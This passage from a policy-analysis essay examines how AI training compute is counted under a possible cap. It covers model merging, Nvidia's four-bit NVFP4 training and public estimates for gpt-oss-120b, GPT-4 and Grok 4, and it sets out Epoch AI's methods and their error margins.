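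By June 2025 DeepSeek had released six models with the V3 architecture, including R1, which was trained to reason step by step. Models with the same architecture are easy to merge, since each parameter in one has a counterpart in the others. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that about 20 per cent of R1's compute went into training after pre-training. If the base model used 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, that is another 0.8 × 10^24. A merger of R1 with V3 would then count as 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Adding the two models' totals would give 7.4 × 10^24, because it counts the base model twice.

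When trained models become the experts of a new sparse model, Erben and colleagues count only the largest, arguing that the combination uses existing abilities and does not necessarily create new ones. They also don't add together the compute of separate models that share out incoming questions, because no parameters change.

These rules can give different totals for the same training. If a developer trains ten models from scratch with 10^25 FLOP each, their compute counts as 10^26 FLOP when the developer averages them, since they have no common base, but as 10^25 when it uses them as experts in a sparse model. A cap of 2 × 10^25 FLOP would therefore prohibit the averaged model but allow the sparse one. Erben and colleagues concede that developers could use the rule for sparse models to hide compute. They keep it because it is practical and they see no evidence of such evasion, and they suggest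 that regulators reconsider if evidence appears.

Waiting for evidence may be reasonable for a law whose threshold only triggers reporting and safety duties. A cap gives developers a much stronger motive to split up training, because they could train pieces below the limit and join them into a model above it. The Frontier Model Forum's rule of adding up the compute of such pieces closes most of this loophole. Epoch AI's database similarly includes the compute of any pre-trained models that the developer used as components.

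## NVIDIA's four-bit training: how the number format changes the count

DeepSeek did most of the arithmetic for DeepSeek-V3 in eight-bit numbers, which made its chip-hours hard to convert into FLOP. Nvidia has since trained with four-bit numbers. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes a model with 12 billion parameters that Nvidia trained on 10 trillion tokens, mostly in NVFP4, a format that its newer Blackwell chips process directly. In 2026 Nvidia reported two much larger runs, for the language models Nemotron 3 Super and Nemotron 3 Ultra.

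Blackwell chips multiply matrices at least four times as fast in FP4 as in FP16, so a wrong guess about the format can distort a compute count based on the chips used more than it did for DeepSeek-V3. A treaty would also have to specify whether a four-bit operation counts as much toward the cap as a 16-bit one.

### How four-bit training stays stable

Four bits allow only 16 patterns. In NVFP4 they stand for 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with a plus or minus sign. Few values in a real model fit this range, so the software rescales them first. It divides each block of 16 values by a scale factor that turns the largest value into 6. If the largest value is 0.03, the factor is 0.005. A value of 0.011 in that block becomes 2.2, which rounds to 2 and so stands for 0.010. A value of 0.001 becomes 0.2 and rounds to zero.

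The usual convention counts two FLOP per parameter in the forward pass, one multiplication and one addition. The chip multiplies the four-bit values but adds up the products in higher precision.

Such coarse rounding can make training diverge, meaning the loss rises instead of falling. This happened when Nvidia's engineers put every layer of the model into four bits. They found the last few layers the most sensitive and recommend keeping about 15 per cent of the network in higher precision, mostly near the output. Attention calculations and embeddings also stay in higher precision, and the software applies each update to a master copy of the parameters in FP32.

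Outliers are another problem, because one very large value in a block pushes its neighbours towards zero. Before calculating how to change the parameters, the software multiplies both inputs to that calculation by a matrix that spreads each outlier over 16 values. The two transformations cancel out when the software multiplies the inputs together.

The forward pass reads a matrix of parameters by rows and the backward pass reads it by columns. With ordinary blocks, each parameter would get a different rounded value in each pass, and the backward pass would calculate corrections for a slightly different model from the one used in the forward pass. Nvidia avoids this by giving each square of 16 by 16 parameters a single scale factor. It rounds the gradients, the values used to update the model, up or down at random, with the nearer number more likely. Always rounding to the nearest number can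 push many gradients in the same direction, and random rounding replaces that bias with random error.

The engineers tested these measures by starting from a copy of the 12-billion-parameter model taken 3.43 trillion tokens into training and removing one measure at a time. The loss got worse in every case.

### What the four-bit runs achieved

The 12-billion-parameter run took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP by the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token. Nvidia also trained the same design on 10 trillion tokens in FP8. The four-bit model's loss stayed within 1 per cent of the FP8 model's for most of training and ended slightly more than 1.5 per cent higher. On MMLU-Pro, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning, the four-bit model scored 62.58 per cent and the FP8 model 62.62. The four-bit model scored 3 points higher on a set of school mathematics problems and 3 points lower on a set of programming tasks,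 a gap that Nvidia suspects is noise.

The 2026 runs were large enough to matter for a cap. Nemotron 3 Super has 12.7 billion active parameters, and Nvidia pre-trained it on 25 trillion tokens, or 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP. Nemotron 3 Ultra has 55 billion active parameters and was pre-trained on 20 trillion tokens. That comes to 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP, twice the simple count for DeepSeek-V3. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), Nvidia calls that run the largest demonstration of stable and accurate NVFP4 training that it knows of.

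*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) lists the exceptions to the four-bit rule. The last 15 per cent of the network ran in BF16, as did the embeddings, the attention projections and the extra layers that predict several tokens ahead. One part of the Mamba layers, which do much of what attention does in other models, ran in an eight-bit format. The white paper *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) reports that in a smaller Nemotron model, up to 40 per cent of the values in that part became zero in four bits.

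Four-bit rounding affected even the stable run. By the end of pre-training, the gradients of 7 per cent of Super's parameters were exactly zero. When Nvidia trained a smaller model twice on a trillion tokens, the four-bit version had about three times as many zero gradients as the BF16 version. The engineers also switched Super to eight bits for 1.6 trillion tokens late in training. The loss improved but the test scores did not, so they kept the four-bit version.

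Nvidia's engineers copied Ultra after 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens, continued each copy in BF16 for 74 billion tokens and compared the losses. The four-bit run's loss was on average less than 0.4 per cent worse. Nvidia reports no complete BF16 run of Ultra, so the comparison may miss damage from earlier four-bit training that a short stretch in BF16 could not repair. The Ultra run diverged at one point, but switching to BF16 did not fix it, which suggests that the format was not the cause.

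*What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) compared complete training runs of a trillion tokens. Four-bit models trained with the best combination of methods ended less than 1.2 per cent behind BF16 for a dense model with 8 billion parameters and less than 0.81 per cent behind for a sparse one with 3 billion active parameters. Putting all layers of the dense model into four bits made training diverge after 300 billion tokens. The ranking of the methods did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens, so short tests are a poor guide to final accuracy. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026), with models of up to 7 billion parameters, found a gap of 0.94 per cent for Nvidia's 2025 method and 0.59 per cent for an improved version. Most of this evidence comes from Nvidia, which sells the chips, though Agrusa's co-authors include researchers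 at the Institute of Science and Technology Austria and the software company Red Hat.

### One chip, three peak speeds

Nvidia's (2026) datasheet for a server with eight B200 chips, the Blackwell generation's main data-centre product, gives dense speeds of 72 quadrillion FLOP/s in FP4 and 36 quadrillion in FP8. Slides on the chip's design by Tirumala and Wong (2024) show that it performs half as many operations per clock cycle in FP16 as in FP8. The table gives the resulting speeds per chip and the count for a run of one million chip-hours (about 2,000 chips for three weeks) at 40 per cent utilisation.

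| Number format | Peak speed of one B200, dense (trillion FLOP/s) | Count for one million chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| FP16 or BF16 | 2,250 | 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP |
| FP8 | 4,500 | 6.5 × 10^24 FLOP |
| FP4 | 9,000 | 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP |

An outsider who knew the chips, hours and utilisation exactly, but not the number format, could not tell whether this run had passed the EU's 10^25 threshold. The fourfold range is 0.60 orders of magnitude, more than half of a tenfold safety margin. The datasheet also gives speeds twice as high, which assume fine-grained sparsity. An analyst who used the FP4 speed with sparsity for a dense BF16 run would overstate its compute eightfold.

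The range is wider on the next version of the chip. Nvidia lists its dense four-bit speed as 15 quadrillion FLOP/s, compared with 10 quadrillion for the fastest version of the original Blackwell. The FP16 and FP8 speeds did not rise in proportion, so four-bit arithmetic is six times as fast as FP16 and three times as fast as FP8. If halving the length of the numbers doubled the speed, as the rule of thumb says, it would be only four times as fast as FP16 and twice as fast as FP8.

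In practice the gap is smaller, because no known large run uses FP4 throughout. If 85 per cent of the operations run in FP4, at four times the speed of BF16, and the rest run in BF16, the arithmetic takes 36 per cent as long as it would entirely in BF16. That makes the B200's effective peak about 6,200 trillion FLOP/s, 2.8 times its BF16 peak. Utilisation may also be lower when measured against a higher peak, as it was for DeepSeek-V3.

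Outsiders often have to guess the number format. Epoch AI assumed FP16 for ImageGPT because a major company trained it in 2020. MedBERT was trained for a week on a single chip, but it is not known which format was used or whether the training used the chip's matrix circuits. Epoch AI estimates that this could change the count by a factor of four. Epoch AI now uses a language model to classify the formats in its database, and a check on 192 models found that 4 per cent of the classifications were wrong.

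### Assuming the shortest format

Erben and colleagues' cautious rule of using the shortest format's peak speed was meant only for separate jobs that share a chip, such as training in FP16 and answering users' questions in FP8, because monitoring tools don't show how much of the chip each job used. For a run that changes format partway through, they would use the peak speed of each phase's format.

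In a four-bit run, however, every training step mixes formats. Using the FP4 peak for the 85 per cent example would overstate the compute by a factor of 1.45. The error grows as the share of four-bit work shrinks, reaching a factor of 3.7 if only 10 per cent of the operations ran in FP4.

The rule can only overcount, so it cannot hide a violation, but it could make a lawful run look like one. It is therefore a reasonable starting assumption, which the developer can rebut with its training settings and logs. A developer can also avoid the original problem by running other jobs on separate chips.

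### Counting all operations equally

The simplest rule is to count every operation as one FLOP, whatever its number format. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold in floating-point operations without weighting them by format, and Epoch AI's database doesn't weight them either. Erben and colleagues recommend equal counting. They argue that models trained with the same number of FLOP in different formats differ only marginally in capability, but the one comparison they describe is between FP32 and FP16.

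Research on how precision affects scaling gives a less comfortable picture at first. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained 465 small language models in formats from 3 to 16 bits. They found that shorter numbers make a model behave as if it had fewer parameters:

N_eff = N × (1 − e^(−Pw/γw)) × (1 − e^(−Pa/γa)) × (1 − e^(−Pk/γk))

N is the real number of parameters. Pw, Pa and Pk are the bits used for the parameters, for the values that pass between layers and for stored attention values. Each γ is a constant, fitted to the data, that measures how sensitive that part of the model is to rounding. If all three constants were 2 (an invented value), a model trained in 8 bits would behave like one with 95 per cent of its parameters, a 4-bit model like one with 65 per cent and a 2-bit model like one with 25 per cent. Equal counting would give all three the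 same FLOP count.

The formula explains why developers use short formats. If arithmetic is twice as fast in 4 bits as in 8, a developer can train a larger model in the same time, and in this example the larger size more than makes up for the loss from lower precision. Going from 4 bits to 2 would lose more than it gained. Kumar and colleagues likewise conclude that training larger models in lower precision may be the best use of compute, but that going below 4 bits may not be worthwhile. Their largest test model had 1.7 billion parameters, and they rounded numbers only in the forward pass, without the scaling methods that Nvidia later used.

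Nvidia's results allow a more direct estimate of what a four-bit operation is worth. Under Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law, loss falls as compute to the power −0.05, so a 1 per cent higher loss corresponds to about 1.22 times less compute. The table uses this relationship to convert the final or average loss gaps of the four-bit runs into equivalent reductions in compute.

| Four-bit model | Tokens | Compared with | Loss gap | Compute it is worth, as a factor |
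|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 12 billion parameters (*Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*) | 10 trillion | FP8 | just over 1.5% | 1.35 |
| Dense, 8 billion (Agrusa and colleagues) | 1 trillion | BF16 | under 1.2% | 1.27 |
| Sparse, 3 billion active (Agrusa and colleagues) | 1 trillion | BF16 | under 0.81% | 1.18 |
| Sparse, 8 billion active (*NVIDIA Nemotron 3*) | 1 trillion | BF16 | under 0.6% | 1.13 |
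| Sparse, 55 billion active (*Nemotron 3 Ultra*) | 20 trillion | BF16 continuations | under 0.4% | 1.08 |

The factors may be somewhat low. In another experiment, Nvidia compared NVFP4 with MXFP4, a four-bit format with larger blocks and coarser scale factors. The MXFP4 model's loss was about 1 percentage point further behind BF16, and the model needed 36 per cent more tokens to match NVFP4. The scaling law predicts 22 per cent more compute for that gap. At the measured rate, the largest gap in the table would correspond to a factor of 1.6.

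Erben and colleagues' claim therefore holds fairly well down to four bits, if the developer keeps the sensitive layers in a longer format. Equal counting overstates the effective compute of a four-bit run by a factor of 1.1 to 1.6, or 0.03 to 0.20 orders of magnitude, so the error is on the cautious side.

### Weighting operations by bits

US export controls measure a chip's performance by multiplying its operations per second by the number of bits in the format. A cap could do the same and express all training in 16-bit equivalents, so an FP4 operation would count as a quarter of an FP16 operation.

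Weighting each operation by its bit length would make the hardware-based count much easier. The B200 scores the same in every format, because 2,250 × 16, 4,500 × 8 and 9,000 × 4 all equal 36,000. An inspector would need only the chip-hours and the utilisation, not the format. But on the newer version of the chip, four-bit work scores 1.5 times as high as 16-bit work, so some of the uncertainty would return.

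This rule's weakness is that it measures chip use instead of capability. If 85 per cent of its operations ran in FP4 and the rest in BF16, Nemotron 3 Ultra would count as 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 6.6 × 10^24. Under a cap of 10^25 in 16-bit equivalents, a developer with the same mix could perform 2.8 × 10^25 operations. Even if four-bit rounding cut the whole run's effective compute by a factor of 1.6, the model would match a BF16 run of about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. With Ultra's smaller loss gap, it would match one of about 2.5 × 10^25. The rule would therefore use up 0.2 to 0.4 orders of magnitude of the safety margin even if everyone counted correctly.

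Weights based on measured capability would avoid this, but they would soon be out of date. *QuEST* (2025) reports a training method for which 4 bits gave a better trade-off than any longer format, an improvement on Kumar and colleagues' results. A treaty that had fixed the value of a four-bit operation in 2024 would probably have set it too low.

### What an equal-count cap still loses

If operations in every number format count equally, a cap is still mostly effective at limiting capability but less effective at limiting cost. At 40 per cent utilisation, 10^25 FLOP takes about 3.1 million chip-hours on B200s in BF16, but only 1.1 million if 85 per cent of the operations run in FP4. A developer could do the same forbidden run on a cluster about a third of the size, or in about a third of the time. Anyone watching for secret runs would have to base the number of chips that triggers an inspection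 on the fastest format the chips support.

The cap would also give developers near the limit a reason to train in BF16 instead of FP4. They use FP4 today because it saves time and money, but under the cap they would be limited by operations instead. Training in BF16 would get more capability out of each permitted FLOP, by the same factor of 1.1 to 1.6. Drafters who estimate the danger point from four-bit models should allow for this gain.

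Even shorter formats could cause more trouble. Erben and colleagues discuss BitNet, which replaces most multiplications with operations on one-bit numbers. For such models, they suggest lowering the factor of 6 FLOP per parameter per token to as little as 0.16, based on the energy each operation uses. This conflicts with their rule of counting all formats equally. At 0.16, a developer could train the same model on 38 times as many tokens under the same cap. *QuEST* shows that training can be stable with one-bit parameters and one-bit values between layers, though with a worse trade-off than at four bits. One-bit operations may not be ordinary floating-point arithmetic. Epoch AI already reports integer operations for older models that relied on them, and a cap would need a similar clause to cover models that avoid floating-point numbers.

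## gpt-oss-120b, GPT-4 and Grok 4: estimates from public information

Meta, DeepSeek and Nvidia published the active parameters and training tokens of the models discussed so far, so outsiders can calculate the training compute from those figures. OpenAI and xAI did not publish both figures for gpt-oss-120b, GPT-4 or Grok 4. OpenAI gave the chip-hours for gpt-oss-120b. The detailed figures for GPT-4 come from a leak, and those for Grok 4 rest largely on xAI's remarks about how much larger one run was than another.

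### gpt-oss-120b: chip-hours without a number format

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 and lets anyone download its parameters. The model is sparse and uses 5.13 billion of its 116.8 billion parameters for each token. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that training took 2.1 million H100-hours, or about 7.6 × 10^9 chip-seconds. At 30 to 50 per cent utilisation, that gives 2.2 × 10^24 to 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP with the H100's FP16 peak and 4.5 × 10^24 to 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP with its FP8 peak. The two ranges do not overlap, and OpenAI does not say which format it used for pre-training. It says only that it kept the experts' parameters in a four-bit format in later training, which helps little because the H100 has no faster mode for four-bit numbers.

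When the number format is unknown, Epoch AI assumes the 16-bit peak for chips like the H100. For gpt-oss-120b, at 40 per cent utilisation, this gives 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP, half of what FP8 would give. The lower figure is probably closer to the truth. DeepSeek trained mostly in FP8, but its chips delivered only 343 trillion useful FLOP/s each. At that rate, OpenAI's chip-hours would give 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

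The utilisation range is uncertain. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an Epoch AI newsletter article, assumed 15 to 35 per cent for pre-training by two Chinese companies, because the H800 has slower memory and links than the H100. That range would put gpt-oss-120b between 1.1 × 10^24 and 2.6 × 10^24 at the FP16 peak. OpenAI did not have the H800's limitations, but its model is even sparser than DeepSeek-V3, and training sparse models tends to use chips less efficiently.

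The number of tokens might have settled the question, but OpenAI says only that there were "trillions". Dividing 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP by 6 × 5.13 billion FLOP per token gives 84 trillion tokens, more than three times the 25 trillion that Nvidia used for Nemotron 3 Super. If OpenAI had also used 25 trillion, the compute would be only 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP and the utilisation 10 per cent of the FP16 peak. So the run either used an unusually large number of tokens or used its chips inefficiently. If it used them inefficiently, the whole range estimated from chip-hours is too high by a factor of 3 to 10.

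The smaller model in the same release has 3.6 billion active parameters, 70 per cent as many as gpt-oss-120b, but took almost ten times fewer chip-hours to train. At DeepSeek's speed, that would be about 12 trillion tokens, an ordinary number. Hence an outsider cannot assume that two models released by one developer on the same day were trained on the same amount of text. It is also unclear whether the 2.1 million hours include the reinforcement learning that followed pre-training, because OpenAI gives the figure under the heading of pre-training but describes it as the total for "the training run".

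### GPT-4: one leak behind every input

OpenAI did not publish the training compute of GPT-4, released in March 2023. The usual figures come from an article by SemiAnalysis, a newsletter about the chip industry, which describes GPT-4 as a sparse model with more than a trillion parameters. LongPort (2023), a news service for investors, relayed the figures on 11 July 2023, and the web page *GPT-4 Tokens* reposts them. They describe about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips running for 90 to 100 days at 32 to 36 per cent utilisation, for a total of 2.15 × 10^25 FLOP.

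The A100's FP16 peak is 312 trillion FLOP/s, so the middle of those ranges gives

25,000 × 95 days × 86,400 seconds × (3.12 × 10^14) × 0.34 ≈ 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP

The extremes give 1.9 × 10^25 and 2.4 × 10^25. Epoch AI lists GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10^25, which it calculated from the training hardware and duration.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the leaked utilisation may well have been calculated from the leaked total. Dividing that total by the peak output of 25,000 A100s gives a utilisation of 32 per cent over 100 days and 35 per cent over 90 days, almost exactly the leaked range. If the utilisation was calculated this way, multiplying peak output by it can only return the same total. Without the leaked utilisation, an analyst using 30 to 50 per cent would get 1.8 × 10^25 to 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, and that range would still depend on a second-hand chip count and duration.

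Other parts of the leak are also rather loose calculations. The cost of 63 million dollars, at one dollar per A100-hour, corresponds to 105 days instead of the stated 90 to 100. The leak also claims that 8,192 H100s could repeat the run in about 55 days, which would require 56 per cent utilisation. At the speed Meta reported for that number of H100s, the run would take 71 days.

Later work has nevertheless used GPT-4's figures as a unit of measurement. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) uses the duration of 90 to 100 days to express the capacity of a Microsoft data centre as 23 GPT-4 runs a month. The leaked compute figure for GPT-4 also affects whether other models reach the EU's threshold. The developer of Inflection-2.5 said that it used 40 per cent of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold. Epoch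 AI instead entered 1.0 × 10^25, which is at the threshold, because the model's test results are better than those of its predecessor, for which the developer had reported that amount.

### Grok 4: scaling up from an earlier estimate

xAI's statements mostly compare its own models. *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon* relays his claim that pre-training Grok 3 took ten times the compute of Grok 2, on 100,000 H100s. Epoch AI puts Grok 2 at 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP, so the claim implies 3.0 × 10^26 for Grok 3. Its own estimate for Grok 3, from the hardware, the training time and xAI's public statements, is 4.6 × 10^26, or 1.5 times as much.

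Epoch AI estimated Grok 4's training compute from what it knew about Grok 3's training and an assumption about how far xAI had scaled it up. It arrived at 246 million H100-hours, but warns that xAI's statements are "often vague". It puts the total at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and in July 2026 it still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run.

A total of 5 × 10^26 FLOP is hard to reconcile with 246 million H100-hours. At the FP16 peak, that many hours could yield at most 8.8 × 10^26 FLOP, and 30 to 50 per cent utilisation gives 2.6 × 10^26 to 4.4 × 10^26. Reaching 5 × 10^26 requires 57 per cent utilisation, or 565 trillion useful FLOP/s per chip, whereas Llama's chips averaged 400 trillion at full scale. At Llama's speed the total would be 3.5 × 10^26. Training in FP8 could in principle explain the higher speed, but DeepSeek used FP8 and its chips came nowhere near 565 trillion.

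Reinforcement learning makes the conversion harder. In this phase the model attempts many problems, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts. Much of the work is generating text, which leaves the chips' arithmetic circuits idle for longer than pre-training does. Denain and Wu assume utilisation of 5 to 20 per cent for reinforcement learning in their main text and 1 to 10 per cent in their appendix.

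According to Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, xAI said it used ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. Reinforcement learning's share of Grok 4's total compute therefore depends on how much Grok 3 used. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that, until recently, pre-training used about 100 times the compute of later phases for most language models. Assuming xAI gave both models the same pre-training, reinforcement learning took about 9 per cent of Grok 4's total if Grok 3 followed that pattern. It took half if Grok 3's reinforcement learning had already used a tenth as much compute as its pre-training.

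A half share could also mean half of the chip-hours or half of the operations. Suppose that each phase used 123 million H100-hours, with a utilisation of 40 per cent in pre-training and 10 per cent in reinforcement learning. Pre-training would then use 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP and reinforcement learning 4 × 10^25, a fifth of the total of 2.2 × 10^26. That total is less than half of Epoch AI's figure for the same number of chip-hours. The uncertainty would matter for a cap of 3 × 10^26, which lies between the two estimates, but hardly at all for a cap of 10^25, which is far below both.

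Epoch AI derived its energy and cost estimates from the chip-hours, so they don't provide separate checks. It reached 310 gigawatt-hours by multiplying the hours by the H100's maximum power of 700 watts, by 2.03 for other equipment, by 1.2 for cooling and power conversion, and by 0.75 because chips rarely draw full power. Its two cost estimates agree at $490 million because both depend on the same 246 million hours, either directly or through the energy calculated from them.

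An inspector with an electricity meter could work backwards from energy to chip-hours, but the result would depend on the overhead factors used. For its database as a whole, Epoch AI uses factors of 1.82 for other server equipment and 1.08 for the building. Their product is about 20 per cent lower than that of the Grok 4 factors.

### Epoch AI's confidence classes

Epoch AI gives the estimates in its database one of three labels, each corresponding to a 90 per cent confidence interval. As an illustration, the last column of the table shows the chance that a run Epoch AI estimates at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP used more than 10^25, assuming that the errors are normally distributed on a logarithmic scale.

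| Label | 90% interval | What puts an estimate there | Chance that the run exceeded 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | within 3× either way | The developer reports the compute or every input, or only the utilisation is missing | 87% |
| Likely | within 10× | Further inputs are ambiguous, such as the number format | 70% |
| Speculative | within 31× | The analyst works from credible ranges for the chips or the training time | 64% |

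The database's example of a Speculative estimate is GPT-4. An error factor of 31 in either direction gives a range from 6.8 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP, a thousandfold spread. The upper end is impossible if the leak is even roughly right, since 25,000 A100s at 50 per cent utilisation would need more than five years to perform that much computation. They would reach the lower end in about two days. The label therefore makes sense only as doubt about the leak as a whole. Epoch AI assigns it as a standard category and did not calculate the width of the range from what it knows about this run.

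Each label covers a model's compute, parameters and dataset size together. It reflects the most uncertain of those that the database records, so a model with well-known compute can carry a poor label because of its data. The labels are also of little use for judging small errors. Epoch AI would label Llama 3.1 405B Confident, which nominally allows a threefold error either way, although the main conventions for counting its compute give totals that differ by less than a fifth.

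By these rules, gpt-oss-120b would probably be rated Likely, because of its number format, and Grok 4 Likely or Speculative. Epoch AI uses different labels in its separate list of models above 10^25 FLOP, where it rates Grok 3 "high-precision" even though the estimate relies partly on statements by xAI and Musk. That list has 33 models, and Epoch AI names another 22 that it believes are below 10^25 FLOP but cannot confidently rule out.

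### Working backwards from test scores

For many closed models, no chip count or training duration is available, even from leaks, so Epoch AI estimates compute from the model's scores on standard tests. For each test, it plots the scores of models with known compute against that compute and fits an S-shaped curve, because scores start near the level of guessing and flatten out near the maximum. It then finds the closed model's score on each curve, reads off the corresponding compute, and takes the median across tests.

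Newer models reach a given score with less compute, so Epoch AI fitted the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. Epoch AI does not use the method for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which can score well because they spend extra compute while answering.

To test the method, Epoch AI left out models whose compute it knew and estimated them from the rest. It gives seven results, from four single models and one test that left out the whole Llama 3 family:

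| Left out | True compute (FLOP) | Estimate (FLOP) | Estimate ÷ truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6 |
| Qwen-2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3 family, smallest | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^23 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3 family, middle | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 3.2 |
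| Llama 3 family, largest | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 1.2 |

The average error is a factor of 2.2, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.1 to 5.0. Two models below the EU's 10^25 threshold received estimates above it. The test covers only models whose compute is known, most of which anyone can download. The method is mainly used on closed models, whose developers may have better training methods, and there is no equivalent test for them. Epoch AI expects the method to overestimate compute for newer models, and for that reason declined to estimate the compute of Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro from its scores.

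A cap on compute assumes that compute tracks capability. Estimating compute from test scores relies on the same assumption in reverse, so a model that scores well will always appear to have used a lot of compute. DeepSeek-V2 got its high estimate because it was efficient. An enforcement body that relied on such estimates would in effect be limiting test scores, and a developer could lower its apparent compute by doing badly on the tests. The estimates also couldn't serve as evidence that the cap works, because compute figures derived from scores will correlate with scores whether or not actual compute does. Epoch AI tells users of its database to exclude such estimates from any study of how compute relates to performance.

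The method is circular only for some purposes. The curves are based on models whose compute analysts know by other means, so an unexpectedly high score is a sensible reason to inspect a developer's chips and logs. Scores cannot replace that inspection, especially when a developer has found a much better training method, because the cap's own assumption fails in that case.

### Checking estimates against later evidence

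The best check on an outside estimate would be to compare it with a true figure that the developer published afterwards. OpenAI has not published one for GPT-4 or GPT-4.5, nor has xAI for Grok 4, so the available checks are partial.

Epoch AI estimates from test scores that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that training it cost "a few $10M's". At 1.50 to 3 dollars per H100-hour and 30 to 50 per cent utilisation, 30 million dollars would buy 1.1 × 10^25 to 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The estimate is at the top of this range, though "a few" could also mean 40 or 50 million dollars, which would raise the range. For the later Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Epoch AI started from a similar remark about cost and gave a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, about threefold either way.

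The estimate for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, was less accurate. Epoch AI lists the model at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, apparently from test scores. Its later study of OpenAI's spending used better evidence about the cluster, including satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona, and estimated that training used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. The middle of those ranges, at 40 per cent of the FP16 peak, gives 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP, four times the estimate from test scores. Even the smallest cluster, the shortest run and 30 per cent utilisation give 9 × 10^25. If the cluster figures are right, the estimate from test scores was a serious undercount, presumably because GPT-4.5 got less capability out of its compute than the curves predict. An inspector who relied on the scores would have placed the model below 10^26 FLOP when it was probably well above.

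Epoch AI argued, without counting compute, that GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5 even though it performed better. Around September 2024, developers had found new ways to improve models by reinforcement learning after pre-training. Epoch AI roughly estimated that these methods let a developer cut pre-training about tenfold and get the same performance. In its illustration, a developer spending $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on later training could instead spend $20 million and $2 million. OpenAI could therefore beat GPT-4.5 with a smaller run. Applying the new methods to a model of GPT-4.5's size would have required more experiments and training data than OpenAI had time for, with competitors close behind.

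The argument supports the claim that GPT-4.5 very likely used more compute than GPT-5 in its final training run, but it doesn't give a FLOP figure for GPT-5. The inputs are uncertain, since Epoch AI says the tenfold saving is based on limited data and varies with the test. According to a footnote, GPT-4.5 also probably cost slightly less than Grok 4's roughly 500 million dollars, while the illustration in the main text uses about 200 million. OpenAI's projected spending on all research compute rose from about 5 billion dollars in 2024 to 9 billion in 2025, and Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included.

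### Closed models of 2026

The most recent closed models often have no estimate to check. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) examined 62 AI systems released up to 12 August 2026, taking their training compute mainly from Epoch AI's data. All 35 systems with downloadable parameters had a figure. Of the 27 closed systems, 19 had none, including every closed release from 2026 in the sample. Costa calls the sample an audit, not a census, so a missing entry does not prove that nobody has made an estimate. But he notes that the gaps are not random and depend on what developers tend to disclose, so the known figures are a poor guide to the unknown ones.

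The list of known runs may also be incomplete. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest run would have reached 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP by July 2026, a year after Grok 4's release, yet Grok 4 was still the largest known run. Growth may have slowed, as Epoch AI thought it temporarily had in 2025, or larger runs may have gone unreported. An outsider cannot tell which. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) points out that the database omits models their developers never announce.

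Company accounts are a newer source. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending on research compute when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. This spending sets only a loose upper limit on the compute of any single run. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took 22.6 per cent of research compute spending at MiniMax, 12.3 per cent at Z.ai and 9.6 per cent at OpenAI in 2024. A limit calculated from the whole budget would therefore be about four to ten times the compute of all the final runs combined. Denain and Wu expect more such data if OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX go public.

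Developers could close most of the gap with very little disclosure. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers reveal about pre-training, counts compute as disclosed if the developer gives it to one significant figure for all stages of training. Rounding to one figure changes the number by at most a factor of 1.5, or 0.18 orders of magnitude, which is smaller than the average error of estimates from test scores. One figure would still be too coarse close to a limit, because a developer that used 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP could correctly report 10^25.

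## The EU AI Act: a legal threshold with a 30% error margin

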